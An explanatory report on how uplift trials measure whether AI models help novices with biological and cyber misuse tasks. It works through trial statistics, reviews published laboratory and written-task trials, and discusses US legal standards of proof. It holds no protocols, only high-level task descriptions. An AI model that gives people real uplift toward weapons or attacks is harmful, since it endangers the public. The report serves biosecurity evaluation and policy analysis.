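# Statistical significance, trial power and legal standards of proof for AI misuse uplift

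## What does an uplift trial measure, and how is its result expressed?

Misuse uplift is how much access to an AI model improves a person's performance on a task relevant to misuse. The concern is mostly about biology and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model that explains laboratory work to a student might do the same for someone who wants to make a dangerous virus. AI companies first tested for this danger with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions put to the model. By early 2025 models were beating specialists on them. A researcher recalls in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But benchmarks don't test the user, and a beginner would still have to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and do the work by hand.

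An uplift trial measures how much access to an AI model changes people's performance on a task. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, give everyone the same task and compare the results. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 16 experts who have experience of such studies, reports that the results increasingly inform decisions about releasing and regulating AI models. The studies discussed, in biology and other fields, had a median of 110 participants. Most of the difficulties with this evidence arise because that sample is small for such important decisions.

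### Why uplift is a comparison

Definitions of uplift include a baseline, because the AI does not deserve credit for a task the person would have managed with a search engine. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) defines uplift as people performing better than they would with internet-only resources. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) counts only the increase in ability beyond what public tools alone provide. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, quotes a definition that compares the model with "status quo tools" such as internet search. However, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI has used the word for improvement from one model version to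 the next, with no human in the comparison.

The usual design gives one group, the control group, the internet and the other group the internet plus AI. Each group is called an "arm" of the trial. Without a control group, a count of successes reveals very little about whether AI helped. *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter of the handbook on scientific evidence for American judges, gives the example of lung cancer, which people once blamed on fumes from road tar because many patients lived near freshly tarred roads. Epidemiologists then compared rates and found that people away from the tar got lung cancer about as often.

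Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except their tools. If participants chose their own tools, those who picked AI might also be more skilled or more determined, so their success would be weak evidence of the model's effect. Random assignment still leaves some imbalance by chance, and the statistics below estimate how much difference chance could make to the result.

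The result depends on the choice of control. Search engines now show AI-written summaries, so researchers have to enforce an "internet alone" condition. One expert told Paskov and colleagues to expect more cheating than in a drug trial, where patients in the control group probably cannot get the drug. Control participants who secretly use a chatbot make the AI look less useful than it is. Researchers cannot hide from participants whether they have a chatbot, but they can hide it from whoever marks the work, as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

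### One invented trial

Suppose researchers recruit 200 people with no laboratory training and randomly assign 100 to each arm. Everyone has eight weeks to complete the same laboratory task, and an assessor marks each person's work as a success or a failure. Ten people succeed with the internet alone, and 16 succeed with the internet and AI.

Statisticians call the share of people with a given outcome the "risk", even when the outcome is a success. The risk difference is 16% minus 10%, or 6 percentage points, which means six extra successes for every hundred people given AI. The risk ratio is 16% divided by 10%, or 1.6, where 1 would mean no difference and 2 a doubling. About ten of the sixteen people who succeeded with AI would probably have succeeded anyway, and nobody can tell which ten. The ratio doesn't show the starting point, since a rise from 50% to 80% and a rise from 1% to 1.6%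 both give 1.6. Both the difference and the ratio are estimates, and another 200 people would have given somewhat different ones.

How easily could luck alone have produced the gap? Assume for the sake of argument that AI makes no difference, an assumption that statisticians call the null hypothesis. The best guess at everyone's chance of success is then 26 out of 200, or 13%. With 100 people per arm, the gap between the arms would typically wander from zero by about 4.8 points, a figure known as the standard error:

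√(0.13 × 0.87 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.048

The observed gap of 6 points is about 1.26 standard errors. If AI had no effect on performance in this task, about one such trial in five would still show a gap at least that large in either direction (a probability of 0.21 on the normal curve). This is the p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect.

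The calculation assumes that AI is useless, so the result does not show that there is a 21% chance that AI is useless or a 79% chance that it helps. Reading the number that way is called the transposition fallacy.

The p-value also depends on choices a reader may not see. Counting only gaps in the AI's favour (a one-tailed test) halves it to 0.10. An exact test, which counts the ways 26 successes could be split between two groups of 100, gives 0.29 two-tailed and 0.15 one-tailed. Kaye and Stern think the number of tails matters little so long as the analyst states it and nobody treats 5% as a strict cutoff.

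A result is statistically significant if its p-value falls below a threshold fixed in advance, usually 5%. A result that misses the threshold is called a null result. The invented trial gave a null result. With ten successes in the control arm, the AI arm would have needed twenty, twice as many, to reach significance by the first method. The 5% threshold is a convention, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes 0.5% for novel claims about the effects of AI, with graded labels such as "suggestive" and "strong" instead of a pass or a fail. Whatever the threshold, a significant result isn't necessarily an important one, because a trivial difference will be significant in a huge trial and a large difference can miss the threshold in a small one.

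### The confidence interval

A range is more informative than a pass or a fail. Because a halving and a doubling should count as equally far from "no difference", analysts usually work with the logarithm of the risk ratio, which is 0.47 for a ratio of 1.6. Its standard error comes from the counts:

√(1/16 − 1/100 + 1/10 − 1/100) ≈ 0.377

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from 0.47, then undoing the logarithm, gives a 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio of 0.76 to 3.35. The same procedure without the logarithm gives −3 to +15 percentage points for the risk difference. The data therefore fit reasonably well with an AI that hinders people a little, has no effect, or triples their success rate. The risk ratio's interval contains 1, so the result is not significant. By contrast, Zhang reported an accuracy ratio of 4.16 on computer-based tasks, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87,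 well above 1.

The "95%" describes how often the method works. If many teams ran the same trial and each computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio. The 95% is not the probability that the true ratio lies between 0.76 and 3.35. It is also not the share of repeat trials whose estimates would fall in that range, which simulations cited by Kaye and Stern, for simple averages, put at about 83%. The interval accounts only for chance. It does not reflect other problems that would make the result misleading, such as control participants who cheated or a task unlike anything a real attacker would face.

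*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating a result without overreaching. For the invented trial, the statement would read roughly as follows: among untrained adults attempting this task over eight weeks, access to this model changed the success rate by an estimated 6 points (95% confidence interval −3 to +15) compared with the internet alone, and any wider claim needs more evidence.

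### Power, and the trouble with rare successes

A significance test can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a significant result when there is no real effect, and the 5% threshold limits the chance of this to about 5%. A false negative is a null result when the effect is real, and only the trial's design limits the chance of this. Power is the chance that a trial yields a significant result if a real effect of a given size exists, so it equals one minus the chance of a false negative.

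A trial's power depends on the size of the true effect. If AI truly raised the success rate from 10% to 30%, the invented trial would detect the effect about 95% of the time. For a true rise to 20%, the power is about 50%. For a true rise to 16%, which is what the researchers observed, it is about 24%, so about three in four such trials would report a null result even though the uplift was real. Reaching 80% power for an effect of that size would require nearly 500 people per arm. Kaye and Stern call a null result from a low-power study "inconclusive rather than negative".

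Low power also distorts statistically significant results. If the true gap is 6 points but an observed gap must be at least 9 or 10 points to be significant, every trial that finds significant uplift overestimates its size.

Adding participants does little to make the ratio more precise if almost all of them fail. The large terms in the formula for the ratio's standard error are 1/16 and 1/10, which depend on the number of successes, not the number of participants. The table shows three trials with the same risk ratio.

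| People per arm | Successes without AI | Successes with AI | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | p-value (two-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 16 | 1.6 | 0.76 to 3.35 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 16 | 1.6 | 0.73 to 3.51 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 50 | 80 | 1.6 | 1.29 to 1.99 | below 0.0001 |

The trial in the second row has ten times as many people as the first, but its task is ten times as hard, and its interval for the ratio is slightly wider. Its interval for the risk difference is narrow, from about −0.4 to +1.6 percentage points, which would be useful if absolute numbers were what mattered. The third trial is as small as the first but quite precise, because successes are common. The need for common successes is a problem for misuse research, where the tasks of most concern are ones that beginners rarely complete. Hong and colleagues planned for far more successes than they got,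 and say the shortfall left their trial underpowered.

### The credible interval

People who read a confidence interval usually want to know how probable it is that AI helps, given the results, but the interval does not provide that probability. Calculating it requires a prior probability for each size of effect, based on how likely that size seemed before the trial. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give posterior probabilities. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data, the statistical model and the prior.

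An analyst with no prior view might treat every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely in each arm. For the invented trial, that analyst gets a credible interval of about 0.78 to 3.3, almost the same as the confidence interval, and a posterior probability of about 89% that AI raises the success rate. A more sceptical analyst might start with a prior centred on no difference and be 95% sure that the ratio lies between 0.5 and 2. From the same 26 successes, this analyst gets an interval of about 0.75 to 2.1 and a probability of about 80%.

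Both analysts did the arithmetic correctly. Each gave a probability, which is the form of answer a decision-maker wants, but it depends partly on the analyst's opinion before the trial, called the prior. Kaye and Stern describe such probabilities as necessarily subjective. A confidence interval needs no prior, so it cannot give the probability that a hypothesis is true. Hong and colleagues published both confidence intervals and Bayesian credible intervals for their trial, and the two are easy to confuse.

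### From a range to a yes or no

Some researchers think significance testing is the wrong tool here. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a 2025 paper, argues that pursuing statistical power "does not make sense for uplift studies", because regulators and designers do not currently face a go/no-go choice and would learn more from a rich description of how people work with the AI. That seems sound as advice on what to record in a laboratory, but it is harder to accept as an account of what the results are for. Companies decide whether to release a model, agencies decide whether to impose a restriction, and courts find for one side or the other. The post for METR describes policymakers who demand clean "yes/no" answers from a science full of caveats.

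Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, set out a rule that gives such an answer. An uplift counts as material if it is significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple comparisons and is at least 10% of the measure's range. The uplift in success rate in the invented trial meets neither condition, because its p-value is 0.21 and it is 6 points rather than the required 10. But the confidence interval extends to 15 points, so the trial has not ruled out an uplift well above the rule's minimum.

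## What have uplift trials found so far?

The largest laboratory trial so far resembles the invented one, except that even fewer people succeeded. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. No earlier trial had so many beginners do laboratory work for so long, so its results will probably be among the first cited in a dispute about uplift.

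### How the Active Site trial worked

Participants worked alone over 39 four-hour sessions. Staff told them what each task should produce but not how to do it, and they had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The 76 people in the control arm could use search engines, videos, textbooks and online forums, but could not post questions. Firewalls blocked chatbots and AI search summaries. The 77 people in the AI arm had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including two released during the trial. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters companies use to catch dangerous requests, so those filters cannot have held the AI arm back. Everyone had four hours of chatbot training before being randomly assigned to an arm. In exit surveys, four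 people in the control arm reported occasionally using AI, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

The trial's design makes it hard for researchers to bias the result, even unconsciously. The team pre-registered the trial by filing its main outcome and statistical test with a public registry before participants started work. An independent statistician ran the random assignment. Apart from two coordinators who collected the samples, nobody on the staff knew which participants had AI, and the assessors received samples from both arms mixed together.

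The researchers changed some of the rules after the trial began. On the second day, when few people were passing the first task, they let participants move on with a less exact result. Before anyone had submitted DNA for assessment, they lowered the amount required. After the eight weeks, they lowered the pass mark for producing the virus because they had supplied too little material for the original mark to be realistic. They also replaced the planned statistical test, which is unreliable when successes are few, with Fisher's exact test. They made all these changes before learning who had been in which arm, so they could not have chosen the changes to favour a result, though a lawyer attacking the trial would still ask about them.

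### The main result

The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The AI arm's completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher.

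The p-value is 0.759, which is so high because the researchers had pre-registered a one-tailed test and the AI arm did slightly worse than the control arm. If AI made no difference, the AI arm would do at least this well in about three trials in four.

The trial does not show that AI set people back. Only nine people in the whole trial completed the sequence, and Active Site notes in its summary that one or two lucky participants can swing a result like that. Two more successes in the AI arm would have moved the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. The interval is compatible with AI more than doubling a beginner's chances or cutting them by three quarters. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

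### Growing cells, and who counts as a participant

The AI arm did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant across all 153 participants. On three of those four, success rates with and without AI were 82% and 78% for handling small volumes of liquid, 18% and 12% for producing the virus, and 10% and 7% for measuring genetic material. The AI arm did slightly worse at assembling DNA, with a success rate of 16% compared with 18%.

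The remaining task, growing cells, came closest to statistical significance. In the AI arm, 53 of 77 people (69%) succeeded, compared with 42 of 76 (55%) in the control arm. The risk ratio was 1.25 (interval 0.97 to 1.62), and the p-value was 0.059, just above the 5% threshold.

Hong and colleagues also analyzed only the 128 people who stayed in the study, which in practice meant attending at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In this group, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI (80%), compared with 40 of 64 without it (63%). The ratio barely changes, to 1.28, but the interval is now 1.02 to 1.63 and the p-value is 0.025. Whether the trial's result for this task is statistically significant therefore depends on whether dropouts are counted.

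The analysis of all 153 people is safer. Random assignment made the two arms alike on average, and removing people afterward can undo that. For example, if AI kept some weaker participants from quitting, the comparison among those who stayed would be biased. Similar numbers dropped out of the analysis in each arm, 12 in the control arm and 13 in the AI arm, but the kinds of people who left may still have differed.

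There are other reasons to discount the p-value of 0.025. It comes from a one-tailed test, and counting differences in both directions would double it to about 0.05, which is the threshold for significance. It is also one of four secondary outcomes, and the researchers did not correct for multiple tests, arguing that each task reflects a separate skill and that a correction would be too strict. The simplest correction would have divided the 0.05 threshold by four, to 0.0125, and the result would not have been significant.

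Still, other data on this task also favor the AI arm. People in that arm succeeded about six days earlier on average (P = 0.02), and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four. AI probably helped beginners grow cells. The evidence is decent but weaker than the smaller p-value suggests.

### What happens when the tasks are pooled

Because so few participants succeeded at the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues fitted one Bayesian model to all five tasks. They assumed that the AI's effects on the different tasks are related but not identical, so the plentiful data on growing cells help to estimate the effect on tasks where hardly anyone succeeded. The model also includes a skill level for each participant, since some people are better at this work than others.

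The model's estimated risk ratio for the core sequence is 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35), with a 77.8% probability that AI helps at all. For a "typical" task of the same kind that was not in the trial, the estimated risk ratio is 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any uplift.

The estimate for the core sequence has thus risen from 0.79 to 1.32 without any new participants. Nine successes carry little information, so the model relies on the individual tasks, where the AI arm mostly did better. That is fair only to the extent that AI's help with growing cells predicts its help with assembling DNA, and in the raw numbers the AI arm did worse on the DNA task. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it gives a reasonable best guess but is a poor test. However, the other Bayesian models they tried gave broadly similar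 pooled estimates.

The confidence interval for the primary outcome and the credible interval for a typical task happen to have the same upper limit, 2.62, so readers can easily mix them up. Active Site's summary also gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 in a sentence that begins with confidence intervals, but that range appears to be the credible interval for the core sequence.

The most favourable evidence for uplift concerns partial progress. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and found that a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm had completed each step in 21 cases (16 of 17 in Active Site's summary). Their statistical model gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. However, the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead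 is counted again at later steps. Hong and colleagues argue that people who got further might have finished with more time, which is plausible because the trial stopped after eight weeks, a deadline that a real attacker would not have.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, a job of about three days. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model.

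Three of the five people with AI finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without had finished. A chemical test confirmed the product for three people with AI and two without.

The pilot had only five people in each group, so it could show very little. With one success in the control group, the result would have been significant at the 5% level on an exact two-tailed test only if all five people in the AI group had succeeded. The risk ratio for first attempts is 3, with an interval of roughly 0.45 to 20 by the method used for the invented trial. Specialists also stepped in when participants got stuck, so the control group was not working from the internet alone. The researchers acknowledge that the pilot lacked power and call its results consistent with uplift, but the results are also consistent with no uplift.

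The pilot was mainly meant to test whether such a measurement is possible. The researchers found their task too easy to reveal much, since people without AI mostly managed it, so they recommend that later trials use tasks almost nobody in the control group can finish. If AI turns such a task from impossible into routine, a small trial will show it. But if the true effect is modest, successes will be rare in both arms and the trial will be as imprecise as Active Site's.

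### The study of written and computer-based tasks

The strongest evidence of uplift comes from tasks people do on a screen. Zhang and co-workers at Scale AI, an AI training-data company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. Ten of them, who had no science background, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, with AI for some tasks and without it for others. The other 47, who had technical training and some programming experience, typically did one long computing task each, either with AI or without it.

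The researchers randomly assigned the second group but put the first on a fixed alternating schedule, so only part of the study is strictly a randomised trial. Alternation has the advantage of comparing each person with themselves. But the results for six of the eight problem sets come from the ten people in the first group, and another ten might have used the AI better or worse.

Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study presents its headline ratio of 4.16 as a gain in accuracy, but the main text labels the interval around it as an odds ratio interval. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Going from 5% to a little over 17% multiplies the odds by about four and the success rate by about three and a half, so 4.16 is best read as an odds ratio. The effect is large on either scale, but a table of risk ratios that included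 4.16 would need a note.

The gaps were sometimes wider on individual tests. Scores rose from 0.05 to 0.28 on a virology troubleshooting test and from 0.10 to 0.41 on a test about human pathogens. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert results, although the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

AI gave no advantage on one of the eight sets, a long virology problem on which the control group scored 0.58 and the AI group 0.53. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper. They suspect that this removed much of the AI's benefit, because participants had to read for the information rather than search for it. If they are right, part of the uplift on written tasks comes from finding the right source quickly. The result is shaky, though, because the researchers also accidentally left a required section out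 of the instructions.

### Later trials and company tests

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, May 2026) reports a trial on hacking that was about as large as Active Site's. RAND, an American research institute, ran it for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, and half the participants did so with AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

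The uplift in completing a whole attack was generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the two harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. The novices gained most on the opening questions, which Aguirre and colleagues attribute to basic skills and the motivation to carry on. This resembles the partial progress in Active Site's trial. Half of the people with AI ran into refusals, unlike Active Site's participants, so this trial measures uplift from models with at least some safeguards working.

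AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reported bigger effects in biology. According to Transformer's news article on the report, *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as non-experts with only the internet. This finding belongs with the written tasks because participants produced a plan, even if AISI checked the plans against real laboratory work. Transformer also reports that AISI's internal studies found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. That finding alone does not establish uplift, because some novices also succeed without AI. Hong and colleagues describe the hands-on studies before theirs, including AISI's, as very small (ten people or fewer), short, or both.

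AI companies publish some trials in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes two biology uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic scenarios. *Section 2*, a page of outside notes on the card, reports that participants using the new model averaged 4.3 critical failures in their virology protocols, against 6.6 for those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. These figures compare one model with another, so they don't measure how much more either model helps than the internet does. In the scenario trial, no plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Older company trials, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in 2025, also scored written work. In Anthropic's trial, people spent up to two days drafting plans.

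The table gives the main results. The Los Alamos interval comes from the method used for the invented trial, and the other figures are the researchers' own.

| Study | People | Task | With AI against without | Ratio and 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Three core laboratory tasks | 4 of 77 against 5 of 76 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Growing cells, everyone | 53 of 77 against 42 of 76 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
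| Hong and colleagues | 128 | Growing cells, without dropouts | 51 of 64 against 40 of 64 | 1.28 (1.02 to 1.63) |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 10 | Three-day laboratory task, first attempt | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5 | 3 (0.45 to 20) |
| Zhang | 57 | Written and computer-based biology | over 17% against about 5% | odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 | Easiest simulated cyberattack | novices 18 points higher, technical participants 5 | uplift generally not significant |

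### Why AI helps more on paper than at the bench

Chance alone does not easily explain the difference between the results on written and laboratory tasks. Expressed as an odds ratio, the measure Zhang used, Active Site's main result is about 0.78, with an interval of roughly 0.2 to 3.0. A rough test of the difference between the two studies gives a p-value of about 0.02. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, also concludes from the two studies that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

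The simplest explanation is that the model can do a written task itself, so a participant can paste in the question and hand in the answer. In Zhang's study, the models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, for instance, the best model scored 0.49 and novices with AI scored 0.25, so many participants would have scored higher by copying the model's answers.

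A model cannot hold a pipette or look into an incubator, so it can help at the bench only through the beginner using it. Many of Active Site's participants made limited use of the AI they had. About 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image for analysis, and both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the last, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

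Results also depend on scoring, because a test gives credit for each right answer, whereas a laboratory procedure fails if any essential stage fails. In Active Site's control arm, 55% of people succeeded at growing cells, 18% at assembling DNA and 12% at producing the virus. If those successes were unrelated, about 1% of people, or one of the arm's 76, would have managed all three. Five did, so the same capable people seem to have succeeded throughout. An AI that gets a weaker participant through one stage doesn't increase the number of people who complete all three if that participant then fails at another.

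Researchers disagree about what stops beginners. Active Site's results fit poorly with one common explanation, tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people pick up through practice and struggle to put into words. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard for this reason, but beginners did far better at it than predicted, and AI's advantage was clearest on this task. The only task on which the AI arm did worse was assembling DNA, even though it involves a good deal of computer work, which AI should be good at.

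Hong and colleagues report that the models often gave wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reanalyses the chat transcripts and also attributes part of the low uplift to bad advice. It found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak), published a few days earlier, warns against relying on inexperience as a safeguard, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

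The choice of participants may also have lowered the laboratory figures. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology could gain more than complete beginners, since they ask better questions and notice more errors. In the cyber trial, however, novices gained more than technical participants on the easiest attack. Neither study compared beginners with people who had basic biology training on laboratory work.

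If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the laboratory results will soon be out of date, because they come from the models of mid-2025. This has already happened in cybersecurity. RAND published its human trial of 2025 models in late May 2026. Four weeks later, on 25 June, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the AI of April 2026 made hacking skills much more widely available than the 2025 models had.

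## Who would have to prove uplift, and to what standard?

Most of the laboratory evidence on uplift is inconclusive, and when evidence is inconclusive, courts rule against the side with the burden of proof, which is the side that has to prove the disputed fact. A trial like Active Site's will not be enough for people suing an AI company if they must prove that its model gives attackers real help, or for the company if it must prove that the model gives no such help.

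*Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) separates two duties that lawyers call the "burden of proof". The burden of production is the duty to offer enough evidence to avoid losing by default, and the burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the judge or jury. The results of a small uplift trial might meet the burden of production, if the judge admits them as evidence, but still fall well short of persuading anyone. Below, "burden of proof" means the burden of persuasion.

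### How sure does a court have to be?

The standard of proof sets how sure the judge or jury must be. Most American civil cases require a preponderance of the evidence, which means the fact is more probable than not. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the side with the burden of proof loses. Clear and convincing evidence is a higher civil standard, which means the fact is highly probable.

The leading case on choosing a standard is Addington v. Texas (1979), in which a mother asked a court to commit her son to a mental hospital indefinitely. The US Supreme Court wrote that the standard of proof "serves to allocate the risk of error between the litigants" (quoted in Hazel, *Asymmetric Error Costs in Civil Law*, 2024). In an ordinary dispute over money, the two sides share that risk about equally, so a preponderance of the evidence is enough. The Court thought that a person facing confinement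 should bear less of the risk than the state, so it required at least clear and convincing evidence.

The Court did not require the criminal standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt, partly because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never be able to meet it. A plaintiff whose only evidence is small uplift trials could argue that courts should again allow for the limits of the science. But the Court was choosing between two standards above the preponderance, and its reasoning gives little support for one below it.

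Colorado v. New Mexico (1984) gives the usual definition of clear and convincing evidence. Colorado wanted to divert water from a river that people in New Mexico already used. The Supreme Court required evidence that would give the factfinder "an abiding conviction" that Colorado's factual claims were "highly probable". Colorado lost, largely because it offered general claims about water savings and future uses instead of specific evidence.

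Courts rarely put numbers on standards of proof. An exception is United States v. Fatico (1978), a dispute about what the government had to prove at a sentencing hearing. The opinion reports a survey of ten federal trial judges in New York. All ten put the preponderance standard at just over 50%. Eight put clear and convincing evidence between 60% and 75%, while one called that standard elusive and unhelpful and one could not give a number. For proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the answers ran from 76% to 95%.

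Figures from ten judges at one court almost fifty years ago are a weak basis for converting legal standards into probabilities, and no judge has to follow them. As a rough guide, though, a preponderance of the evidence means a little over 50%, and clear and convincing evidence means somewhere between 60% and 75%. Each figure is a posterior probability, which is the probability after the court has considered all the evidence.

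Courts usually raise the standard to protect whoever a wrong decision would hurt most. Hazel lists civil cases where they have done this, including deportation, the termination of parental rights, defamation and challenges to patents. In an uplift case, a higher standard would therefore normally favour the AI company. Hazel doubts that a higher standard would make much difference, and argues that raising it is the least reliable way to protect a defendant, because jurors struggle to tell the standards apart.

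Kaplow's more basic objection is that courts should set the strength of evidence they require by weighing the benefits and harms of acting, as doctors do. A doctor deciding whether to operate considers how much surgery would help a sick patient and harm a healthy one, not only whether the patient is more than 50% likely to be ill. Kaplow says the medical analogy is fairly close where a legal rule regulates future conduct, as an order restricting an AI model would. The argument is persuasive for such orders, because missing a catastrophe and restricting a model needlessly are plainly not equal mistakes. However, it is a proposal for reform, and a plaintiff seeking damages today must still show that their claim is more than 50% likely to be true.

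### Where a dispute about uplift could arise

The table lists the main American proceedings in which uplift could be in dispute. It includes California's rules where relevant, because several leading AI companies are based there.

| Proceeding | Who has the burden | What that side must show | Who loses if the evidence on uplift is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence suit | The injured person | Carelessness that caused the harm, by a preponderance | The injured person |
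| Product-liability suit over a design (California's risk-benefit test) | The injured person on causation, then the developer on the design | The design caused the harm; then its benefits outweigh its risks, both by a preponderance | The injured person on causation; possibly the developer on the design |
| Claim for punitive damages in California | The injured person | Malice, oppression or fraud, by clear and convincing evidence | The injured person, who can still keep ordinary damages |
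| Preliminary injunction in federal court | The party seeking it | Likely success, likely irreparable harm, and that fairness and the public interest favour the order | Usually the party seeking it |
| Permanent injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law | The party seeking it | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, by a preponderance | The party seeking it |
| Court review of an agency's decision | The challenger | The decision was arbitrary or lacked substantial evidence | Usually the challenger |

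### Suits for damages

Suppose someone uses a chatbot's advice to make a weapon, and a victim sues the developer for negligence. Uplift matters to two things the victim has to prove. One is carelessness, since a careful company would take more precautions with a model it knew could help attackers. The other is causation, because the developer can argue that the attacker would have succeeded anyway with a search engine. An uplift trial addresses that argument directly, but it estimates an average effect across volunteers, while the victim's case concerns one attacker.

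Florida's suit against OpenAI raises a similar issue. The complaint by the Florida Department of Legal Affairs alleges that ChatGPT has "aided and abetted" mass shooters. According to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a summary by the privacy organisation EPIC, the state wants the court to find a public nuisance and a breach of OpenAI's duty of care to Florida consumers. If the state relies on the shootings to prove harm, OpenAI will probably ask what the shooters could have done without ChatGPT.

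Product liability could be more favourable to victims in California. Under Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), if a plaintiff proves that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. An AI developer would then have to persuade the jury that the danger of misuse was small enough to accept, and an inconclusive uplift trial would be of limited help. This is the clearest way uncertainty about uplift could count against a developer in an ordinary American civil suit. But the plaintiff would first have to convince the court that an AI model is a product, and would still have to prove causation.

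Punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, require stronger proof. Under section 3294 of California's Civil Code, a plaintiff must show "oppression, fraud, or malice" by clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes despicable conduct carried out with willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, a senior person must have done the act, authorised it or knowingly approved it.

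The higher standard applies to the company's state of mind, while the victim still has to prove only by a preponderance that the model contributed to the attack. The important evidence is therefore what senior people knew when they released the model. An internal trial that found large uplift would count against them. A null result might help them argue that they acted in good faith, even if the trial was too small to rule out a serious effect.

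### Injunctions

A plaintiff who fears an attack that has not happened yet will probably ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop. The main federal authority on preliminary injunctions, which apply while a case is under way, is Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008). Environmental groups wanted to limit the US Navy's use of sonar in training because it could injure marine mammals. A lower court had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm, but the Supreme Court said the harm must be likely. It added that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm in any case.

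On that test, evidence that a model might help someone build a weapon would usually not be enough. The federal appeals court that covers California accepts "serious questions" about who is right, instead of likely success, if the balance of hardship tips sharply towards the plaintiff. An inconclusive uplift trial could help raise such a question. But the plaintiff would still have to show that irreparable harm was likely, and uplift trials do not measure how many people are trying to carry out an attack.

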